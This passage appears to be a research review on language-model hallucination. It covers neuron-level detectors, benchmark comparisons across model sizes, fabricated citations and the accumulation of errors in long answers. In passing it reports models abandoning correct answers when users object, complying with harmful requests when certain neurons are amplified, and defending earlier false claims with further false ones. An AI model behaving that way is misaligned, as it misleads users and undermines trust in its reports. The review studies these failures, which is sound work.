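For Gemma 2, the researchers used published autoencoders trained on the base model, yet the directions also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that the model learns to recognise names during pretraining and that fine-tuning then makes its refusals depend on that ability, which also fits the account of Claude.

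### H-neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked each of six models trivia questions ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. For each neuron, they calculated

contribution = size of the neuron's part of the layer's output / size of the whole output

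and averaged it over the tokens that carried the answer. They then trained a classifier to identify hallucinations from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that the classifier associated with hallucination are the H-neurons.

The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new responses to trivia questions and to questions about invented things, such as a nonexistent medicine. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

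| Model | Selected neurons per thousand | Trivia | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.01 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

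The selected neurons made up between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 3,000 of the network's neurons. But on trivia questions, random neurons also did better than the 50% expected from guessing, so traces of the difference between right and wrong answers are spread widely through the network. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected neurons did worse than random ones on questions about invented things.

Gao and colleagues next multiplied the H-neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up a right answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. On average, the increase was steeper in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones, and it was not always steady. The researchers conclude that H-neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense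 of truth or safety. This tendency could lead a model to invent a birthday, but the four tests did not measure how often models invent facts in reply to ordinary questions.

Two findings suggest that H-neurons originate in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models also detected hallucinations in the corresponding base models. In most models, fine-tuning also changed the H-neurons' parameters less than those of other neurons. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not report changing these neurons in the base models. The neurons might reflect a lack of knowledge, which also dates from pretraining, without causing the model to guess.

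### Retests of the H-neuron claim

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Gemma, the detector scored 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

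The particular neurons mattered less than the original result suggests. Of the 22 neurons the method selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier's penalty tends to keep one, chosen more or less arbitrarily, and drop the others. With a penalty that instead spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

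Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selection. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so some of the drop might come from the model refusing more often. The result is weak support for the idea that a few neurons control hallucination.

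Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters in six subject areas. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 in the area where they were trained but only 0.56 in the others. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that hallucination has no universal neural signature. But their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable computer code, where a wrong answer is a misclassification rather than an invented fact. Gao's and Cavus's classifiers both transferred much better from trivia to biomedical questions, so failures of factual recall may share a signal that other mistakes lack.

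### Wrong answers from models that know the right one

Models sometimes fabricate an answer even though they can give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly every time they asked. They then asked the same questions within other prompts. One imitated a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

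The models now got some of the questions wrong, and between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers had confidence above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. About a fifth of Mistral-7B's hallucinations after the child's prompt had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. The confident errors also recurred across the two prompts much more often than expected by chance.

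Missing data and limited capacity cannot explain these errors, because the model retrieved the same facts under another prompt. Detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty also miss many of them. However, the researchers chose prompts they expected to cause errors. In the students' prompt, Bob only needs to pass and guessing is better than not answering, so a model may produce wrong answers because it is imitating a mediocre student. The percentages therefore don't show how often these errors occur in normal use.

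### Do larger models judge their own knowledge better?

Early evidence suggested that language models can estimate whether their answers are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions and better at estimating whether their own answers were true. After extra training, the models could also predict whether they would answer a question correctly. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where the predicted probabilities were often inaccurate.

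A model could make such predictions by learning which questions are hard in general. However, Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models with different pretraining data and found that each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's. This suggests a limited form of self-knowledge.

Newer results give less reason to think that size helps. Simhi and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its hallucinations as the smaller Gemma-2-9B, and sometimes slightly more confident. The comparison covered only one pair of models and only facts that the models had learned.

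Models may also have information about their own knowledge that they fail to use. In a Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that, before the model began to answer, separated its wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The direction was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, but the model still gave the wrong answers. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports an example of the opposite error. A model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but said it did not know when the question began by asking whether it knew the answer.

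### A few mechanisms or a diffuse failure?

The experiments point to a few identifiable functions, such as recognising a name, retrieving a fact and declining to answer, but each seems to involve many components. Lindsey and colleagues describe "massive complexity" as their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, one pathway goes through Texas while another links Dallas directly to Austin. Claude answers this question correctly, so complexity alone is not a sign that training failed.

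The Karpathy error gave way to a refusal when the researchers weakened specific features, and the confident errors recurred across different prompts. Both findings count against a general breakdown of an unmanageably large network, which would probably produce erratic errors that are hard to influence through particular features. Models usually do know more about familiar people, so treating a familiar name as a sign of knowledge is a useful shortcut that ordinary training could produce without any fault. Similar recognition signals exist in a model with 2 billion parameters, so they do not depend on great size.

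These studies cover few models, and the most detailed tracing comes from only one. The method used on Claude also does not explain how the model's attention patterns arise. It could therefore miss a failure in the attention heads that retrieve facts, and the Gemma experiments suggest these heads are part of the mechanism.

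## Hallucination rates compared across model sizes

Within a model family, larger models usually produce fewer false statements than smaller ones. The improvement is large on some subjects, small on obscure details, and sometimes absent for requests about things that do not exist. The pattern is much less consistent across developers, because post-training and release date can matter as much as size.

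### Early studies in which size seemed to hurt

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans asked language models questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular myth, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models reproducing web text more closely, including the myths it repeats. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording.

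Pretraining had therefore worked better in the larger models, which made them less truthful on these questions. The result is weak evidence about invented birthdays, because there is no popular wrong date for a model to imitate. It is also a poor guide to current chatbots, because most of the models tested had not been trained as assistants, and post-training has since reduced errors of this kind.

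Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents. Larger models did better, but on rare facts accuracy rose so slowly with size that, if the trend continued, a model would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well. They also removed relevant documents from a training set and trained a new model, which did worse on the affected questions, so the link between document count and accuracy is causal.

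This finding has held in newer models, with recall still depending on frequency in the OLMo checkpoints and in released models of up to 405 billion parameters. However, many chatbots can now search the web for facts that their parameters do not hold.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) seems to support the case against large models most directly. The researchers tested successive GPT, Llama and BLOOM models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions. Many of the replies that had been avoidant became wrong answers, so the conditional hallucination rate rose.

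In many of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, model size and post-training changed together. Avoidance also need not keep falling in later models. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini. The decline in avoidance that the study found probably reflects how developers trained assistants at the time more than any effect of parameter count.

### Long answers with citations

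*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in longer conversations of three turns each. The benchmark, released in February 2026, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

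An automatic judge splits the answers into claims, looks up the cited sources and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human readers 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% on whether it supported the claim. In programming, where models seldom cite anything, the hallucination rate is the share of responses, rather than claims, that install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

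These definitions produce higher rates than counting only false statements would. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not contain it, and replies that make no claims are excluded from the calculation. The table shows the results without web search, in per cent.

| Subject | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
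| Legal cases | 77.3 | 63.5 | 52.8 | 67.1 | 51.8 | 44.8 |
| Research questions | 96.9 | 92.6 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Medical guidelines | 95.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| Coding | 71.0 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 62.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |
| Average | 85.1 | 75.9 | 71.8 | 79.5 | 65.6 | 60.0 |

The average hallucination rate falls with each increase in model size in both families. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 have practically the same rate on medical guidelines, though, so Fan and colleagues slightly overstate the reduction for GPT-5 when they call it consistent across all domains. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, the rate fell by more than 20 percentage points in law and in coding but by only 6 in research and 3 in medicine.

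Fan and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits the evidence on rare facts. Many web pages repeat a paper's title or a function's name, but the details usually appear only in the full text. A larger model has more room to store these details, but they still appear only a few times in its training data.

Changes other than size affected hallucination rates by similar amounts. GPT-5.2, a later release, averaged 58.8%, 13 points below GPT-5. That improvement is about as large as the one from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5. Turning on GPT-5's reasoning mode lowered its average from 71.8% to 64.8%, but reasoning did not help DeepSeek, which scored 76.8% with it and 75.8% without it. On legal questions, more reasoning effort made GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 write more checkable claims but did not steadily reduce the share that failed.

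Web search lowered the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. On research questions, it removed most of the bad references but left many claims that the cited source did not support.

| Model, research questions | Wrong or missing reference | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
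| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

One practical obstacle was that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model could therefore find the right paper and still have to guess at its contents.

Hallucination also became more common in later turns on tasks that required citations. Each answer builds on the whole conversation, including earlier mistakes, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. In coding, the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one part of it.

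### Obscure things and invented things

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. Some questions concerned real but obscure items, such as artworks in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but asked about items the researchers had made up. The models declined more often when asked about the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones.

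Their explanation is that an obscure item leaves a few traces in the training data, while an invented one leaves none. Those traces may be enough to make the name look familiar but not to supply the answer. This resembles the Karpathy error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a well-known name seems to have suppressed the refusal. If so, extra parameters could have mixed effects, since a larger model might recognise more names without learning much about the people or works they name. This remains a guess because the experiment did not compare model sizes.

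Models are much worse at recognising what does not exist when they handle programming requests. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 openly released models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, 270 requests that should have made them object or correct a mistake. Some requests were impossible in principle, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly in a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible but nonexistent software package or feature. A third group included misspelled names of real packages.

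One request was for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", a nonexistent JavaScript package. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, listed configuration options and added a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent.

The next table gives the share of requests for which models wrote ungrounded code. The nonexistent items include JavaScript and Rust packages.

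| Parameters | Models | Released | Impossible requests | Nonexistent items | JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 4 | 2023–2024 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion | 8 | 2024–2026 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 2025–2026 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Dasu and colleagues also ranked the models by size and by hallucination rate and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that a larger model always hallucinated less. The actual correlation was −0.71 for impossible requests (p = 0.002) and −0.47 for nonexistent items (p = 0.059). If size made no difference, a correlation at least as strong as the second would turn up about 6% of the time. With only 17 models, the result doesn't show whether size has a modest effect on hallucination about nonexistent items or no effect.

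Training data can explain the difference between the two kinds of request. Textbooks and lecture notes often state that a famous problem has no solution, so a model can learn this like any other fact. Hardly anybody writes that "dotenv-vault-lite" does not exist. To identify the name as false, a model would have to have learned the real packages thoroughly and treat an unfamiliar name as suspicious, even though programmers keep publishing new packages.

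The wording of the request also mattered. Models wrote ungrounded code for 64% of requests presented as examples for a company's internal documentation and 43% of those from someone who said they were learning. The choice of prompt explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model only 15%. This may partly explain why models were less likely to treat Fan's invented papers as real than Dasu's invented packages. A request to install a package implies that it exists, and made-up package names follow the same conventions as real ones.

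Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues (2025), which similarly found that larger models generally hallucinated less on tasks that called for an answer, but not necessarily on tasks where the right response was to refuse.

### Two pairs from the same families

According to Dasu and colleagues, the cleanest test of size in their study compares two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a family and a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger model hallucinated slightly less often on impossible requests (26% against 30%) and about as often on nonexistent items (80% against 79%).

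The two gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models, and they differ less in size than their names suggest. Total parameters rise from 21 billion to 117 billion, but active parameters rise only from 3.6 billion to 5.1 billion. Jelassi and colleagues found that memory depends mainly on total parameters and reasoning more on active ones. The gpt-oss result therefore shows that a large increase in total parameters did not make a model better at noticing nonexistent packages. It is weaker evidence about the effect of increasing computation per token as well.

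A second pair in the same study had the opposite result. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B hallucinated on 69% of the requests and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 37%, while the refusal rate rose from 18% to 48%. No simple rule about how much a given increase in size will help fits both pairs.

### From conditional rates to overall errors

The most widely quoted evidence that bigger models hallucinate more comes from AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis benchmark of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the conditional rate. In June 2026, the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* quoted rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

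The five models' hallucination rates are weak evidence for the post's claim that the worst models failed to learn to say "I don't know" because of their immense size. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 is also enormous, with 753 billion, and has the lowest rate of the five. The sizes given for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are only estimates, and the five models come from four developers with different approaches to post-training.

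A conditional rate also cannot show how often a user will see a false answer until it is combined with accuracy:

overall error rate = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

The blog post gives no accuracy figures for AA-Omniscience, but the formula still limits how high GLM-5.2's overall error rate can be. Even if GLM-5.2 answered no questions correctly, that rate would be 28%. To match it, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need an accuracy of 1 − 0.28/0.94, or about 70%, and it would need a higher one at any realistic accuracy for GLM-5.2. Because the gap in conditional rates is so wide, GLM-5.2 very probably gives fewer false answers overall.

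Either of the two Claude models could have the lower overall error rate, depending on what share of the questions each answered correctly. If Claude Opus 4.8 answered 40% correctly, its overall error rate would be 0.60 × 0.36, or 21.6%. Claude Fable 5 has a higher conditional rate, but its overall error rate would be below 21.6% if it answered more than 55% correctly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that combines the two, by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones. It gives nothing for an abstention. With accuracy a and conditional rate h, the index is

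a − (1 − a) × h

and it is above zero only when a is greater than h/(1 + h). At DeepSeek's rate of 94%, a model needs an accuracy of more than 48% to score above zero. At GLM's 28%, an accuracy of 22% is enough. The index has the same form as the scoring rule with a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer.

### Invented references in newer models

Some kinds of hallucination have become much rarer over time. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited tests of language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each test, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the effect remained.

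By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. One of the expired findings concerned fabricated citations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references in short literature reviews written by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, although some other models still did.

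The label "expired" would still allow roughly one reference in nine to be fake, since a fifth of 55% is 11%. It also describes the trend across models, which individual models may not follow. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary published the next day, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best current models have rates at or near zero, but adds that any rate above zero is too high.

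Counting letters, which tokenisation makes difficult, is no longer a weakness. The reversal curse, two-step questions, invented package names and hallucination in niche subjects remain problems, though lesser ones. So an error with an architectural explanation can disappear even though nearly all leading models are still transformers, while errors about obscure or nonexistent things have been slower to go.

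The low rate of fake references seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that 39% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims on research questions had a faulty reference, but the models and tasks differ. In a literature review, a model can choose which works to cite and keep to famous ones, whereas half of Fan and colleagues' research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

Queen and Zou compared models by release date, not size, so their trends cannot show whether the improvement came from extra parameters. Newer models also differ in training data and post-training. The study had not been peer-reviewed when UA.News summarized *Nature*'s report on it in *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

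Fake references in published research have become more common. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated references. A separate audit of biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found that the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

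These counts depend on how people use language models as well as how often the models err. Topaz told *Nature* that the increase probably comes from wider use, including of older models. If ten times as many authors use a tool that produces half as many fake references, the number of fakes in the literature still rises fivefold.

### What else differs between large and small models

Dasu and colleagues' results show that comparing models from different developers reveals little about the effect of size. Five of the models they tested have 30 to 32 billion parameters, and their hallucination rates range from 29% for Gemma 4 31B to 68% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B. That 39-point spread is slightly wider than the difference between the average rates of the smallest models (77%) and the largest (40%).

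All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026, so newer training methods may also account for part of the apparent benefit of size. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found a similar mixture of influences on a different behaviour. Whether a model kept to its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it.

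Outsiders often cannot tell how much commercial models differ in size. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not publish parameter counts for the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families. The models' names and prices suggest which are larger, but outsiders cannot calculate how much hallucination falls with each doubling of parameters. The smaller versions may also have received different data or less post-training.

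The published rates also use different denominators, beyond the difference between overall and conditional rates. HalluHard calculates its rates per claim or, for coding, per response. Dasu and colleagues calculate theirs per request, including only requests for which writing the requested code is itself the mistake.

Comparisons within a model family deserve more weight because the models usually have the same developer and more similar training data and post-training. The larger versions did better on average in both families on HalluHard, as did the larger Qwen2.5-Coder, while the two gpt-oss models scored the same. These results are consistent with an experiment by Hron and colleagues, who controlled the training data and found that larger models made fewer errors on the facts they had seen.

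Researchers can also hold training constant by removing parameters from a finished model. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* by pruning, which sets the less important weights to zero. They applied two pruning methods to five instruction-tuned models and had them summarise documents from five datasets. The pruned models hallucinated less than the originals.

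The researchers found that the pruned models' summaries shared more words with the source documents, which suggests that these models hallucinated less because they relied more on those documents. The result may therefore not be evidence that excess size itself causes hallucination. Copying is safe when the prompt contains the answer, but a question about someone's birthday offers nothing to copy, and pruning may have removed weights that stored the date. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar loss of knowledge when they compressed models by rounding the parameters to 4 bits instead of pruning.

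## How errors accumulate within a long answer

A model writing a long answer continues its own text, including any mistakes in it. In pretraining, it predicts each token from the tokens that actually precede it in the corpus, a method called teacher forcing. Even if the model favours the wrong birthplace for someone, its next prediction starts from the right one. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own errors.

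Any network that trains with teacher forcing and then generates one token at a time can have exposure bias, even if it doesn't use attention and nothing went wrong in the training run. A model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly would not have it, because its output would look just like its training text. Real models are imperfect, so one error can lead to text unlike anything they trained on.

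### Early evidence from translation

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this mismatch contributes to hallucination. They trained transformers to translate German medical texts into English, then gave them texts about computing and law, passages from the Koran, and subtitles. Human judges counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. They found hallucinations in 33% to 35% of translations on the unfamiliar subjects and 1% to 2% of those of medical texts. One model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it."

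After the first few words, the models assigned unrelated medical sentences about as much probability per token as correct translations. A translation that began wrongly was therefore unlikely to become less probable than a correct one later.

Wang and Sennrich then trained the models further on translations that the models had generated themselves. This method, Minimum Risk Training, lowers

risk = Σ P(translation) × (1 − similarity to the reference translation)

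where the sum runs over a few sampled translations. Hallucinations on unfamiliar subjects fell to between 26% and 29%, which suggests that exposure bias was a partial cause. But the method also replaces next-token prediction with a score for the whole sentence, so the improvement may not come only from removing the mismatch. Reinforcement learning likewise trains chatbots on their own output, so they may suffer less from exposure bias than base models do.

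### Defending an early mistake

When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, use "snowballing" for false claims that a model makes to support an earlier mistake but can identify as false when asked about them separately.

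"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. More than 95% of the answers began with "Yes" or "No", before any reasoning. This first word was often wrong, possibly because a transformer cannot solve such problems in a single pass, and the explanation then supported the wrong answer. When asked separately about the false claims in these explanations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%. The right reply to these checks was usually "no", so a general tendency to say no could have inflated both figures.

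Telling the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and reduced the error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. Committing to an answer too early was therefore a major cause of the mistakes. But about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong contained snowballed claims.

### Spreading errors or running out of facts

Errors would accumulate in a long task even if early ones did not cause later ones. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with an even chance of making no mistake is

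H = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a model's accuracy is the same at every step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error at 99% accuracy, and about 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy does not stay constant. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. When they planted more errors in the earlier answers, the models updated the total less accurately at turn 100.

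Larger models kept the running total correct for more turns but were still sensitive to earlier errors. Reasoning before each answer removed this sensitivity in Qwen3 models, which were then about as accurate after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could maintain a counter that only increased by one, even over runs where they failed to keep a running total.

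Factual errors may not accumulate the way arithmetic errors do. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies, introduced an error such as a wrong birth date into the first sentence, and let the model continue. Of the claims after that sentence, 91.2% were correct, compared with 90.8% when the opening was unchanged. The error did not measurably reduce the accuracy of later claims, although a more serious one, such as the wrong profession, might have.

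Longer biographies were still less accurate, with the share of correct claims falling from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's most reliable facts come first and then run out, leaving less certain ones. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. Some errors do carry over, such as the wrong references that reappeared in later HalluHard turns, but a decline in accuracy alone is not evidence of snowballing.

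### Do larger models decline faster?

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, claims that bigger models are less reliable because their errors compound faster. The single-author preprint covers eleven Qwen3, OLMo and Llama models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning turned off. The prompts came from the benchmarks FActScore (biographies), LongFact++ (open-ended factual questions) and WildHallucinations (subjects from real chatbot conversations). Claude split the answers into claims and checked them against web searches or, for WildHallucinations, a fixed set of pages. Chakrabarti did not have humans check these labels.

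For each model and benchmark, Chakrabarti fitted

log-odds that a claim is supported = b₀ + b₁ × position + u

where position runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end, and u allows some answers to be more accurate than others throughout. The table gives the results for LongFact++. The end rates and the rises in percentage points are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
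|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% | 23 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% | 15 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 | 1.14 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 31.9% | 39.7% | 45% | 13 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 136.7% | 32% | 19 | 1.11 |
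| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9% | 25.7% | 64% | 13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 55% | 21 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 79.5% | 46% | 20 | 0.90 |

Qwen3-32B declines more over the course of an answer than Qwen3-0.6B, in both relative and absolute terms. But its rate of unsupported claims at the end is 28%, less than half the smallest model's rate at the start. In all three families, larger models make fewer unsupported claims at both the beginning and the end of an answer. The absolute decline is largest for Qwen3-4B, so it does not keep growing with size.

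The relative rise exaggerates the effect of size, because small models have little room to get worse. On FActScore, Qwen3-0.6B starts at 97.0% unsupported, so its rate could not rise by more than about 3% in relative terms. The preprint's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, compares Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B on the same benchmark. The smaller model's rate rises from 90% to 95% and the larger model's from 14% to 46%. The larger model's increase is about six times as big in percentage points and twice as big in log-odds, which the ceiling affects less.

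On LongFact++, the log-odds rise with size overall, though in Qwen3 most of the increase occurs by 4 billion parameters. There is no such pattern on FActScore, where Llama-3.2-1B has the steepest decline in log-odds and OLMo's decline is smaller in the larger model. The FActScore estimates are also imprecise because they are based on only 64 biography topics. The relative rise is 127% ± 60 for Qwen3-14B and 230% ± 79 for Qwen3-32B, so the intervals overlap.

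Large models compare less favourably on WildHallucinations. By the end of an answer, about 85% of Qwen3-32B's claims are unsupported, compared with 70% for Qwen3-14B and 92% for Qwen3-0.6B, although this test used only 48 subjects. Averaged over whole answers, the largest model in each family has a higher share of supported claims than the smallest on every benchmark. Larger models can therefore be called "less reliable" only if reliability means how well a model maintains its initial accuracy.

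A larger model's accuracy could also decline more over an answer because the model has more well-known facts to state first. To show that errors spread, Chakrabarti compared neighbouring claims in answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones. For Qwen3-8B, 50% of claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim and 29% after a supported one, a ratio of 1.71. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 80% and 74%, a ratio of 1.08. The larger model made fewer errors in both cases, and the smaller model's ratio is again limited because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Neighbouring claims may also concern the same obscure detail, so errors can cluster without one causing the next.

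### Bias, risk and the stronger model

Chakrabarti explains the decline by comparing each model with a stronger one, which the preprint calls an oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p is the model's probability and q is the stronger model's. If tokens are drawn according to p, the average squared disagreement splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

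The first part is the squared bias and the second is the risk. Suppose a model gives "July" and "October" a probability of 0.5 each as someone's birth month, while the stronger model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The squared bias is 0.26 and the risk is 1.21. The risk is high because the outcome depends heavily on which month the program happens to pick. Once it picks "July", the rest of the answer has to continue from that month.

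Both risk and bias shrank with model size, but bias shrank faster, so risk's share of the squared disagreement rose from 31% for Qwen3-1.7B to 49% for Qwen3-14B. The stronger model is an imperfect substitute for the truth, since it was usually a larger model from the same family, and about a quarter of Qwen3-32B's own claims on LongFact++ were unsupported. A check against DeepSeek-V3 reproduced the main pattern around the first false claim, in which the model's own uncertainty fell back faster than its disagreement with the stronger model.

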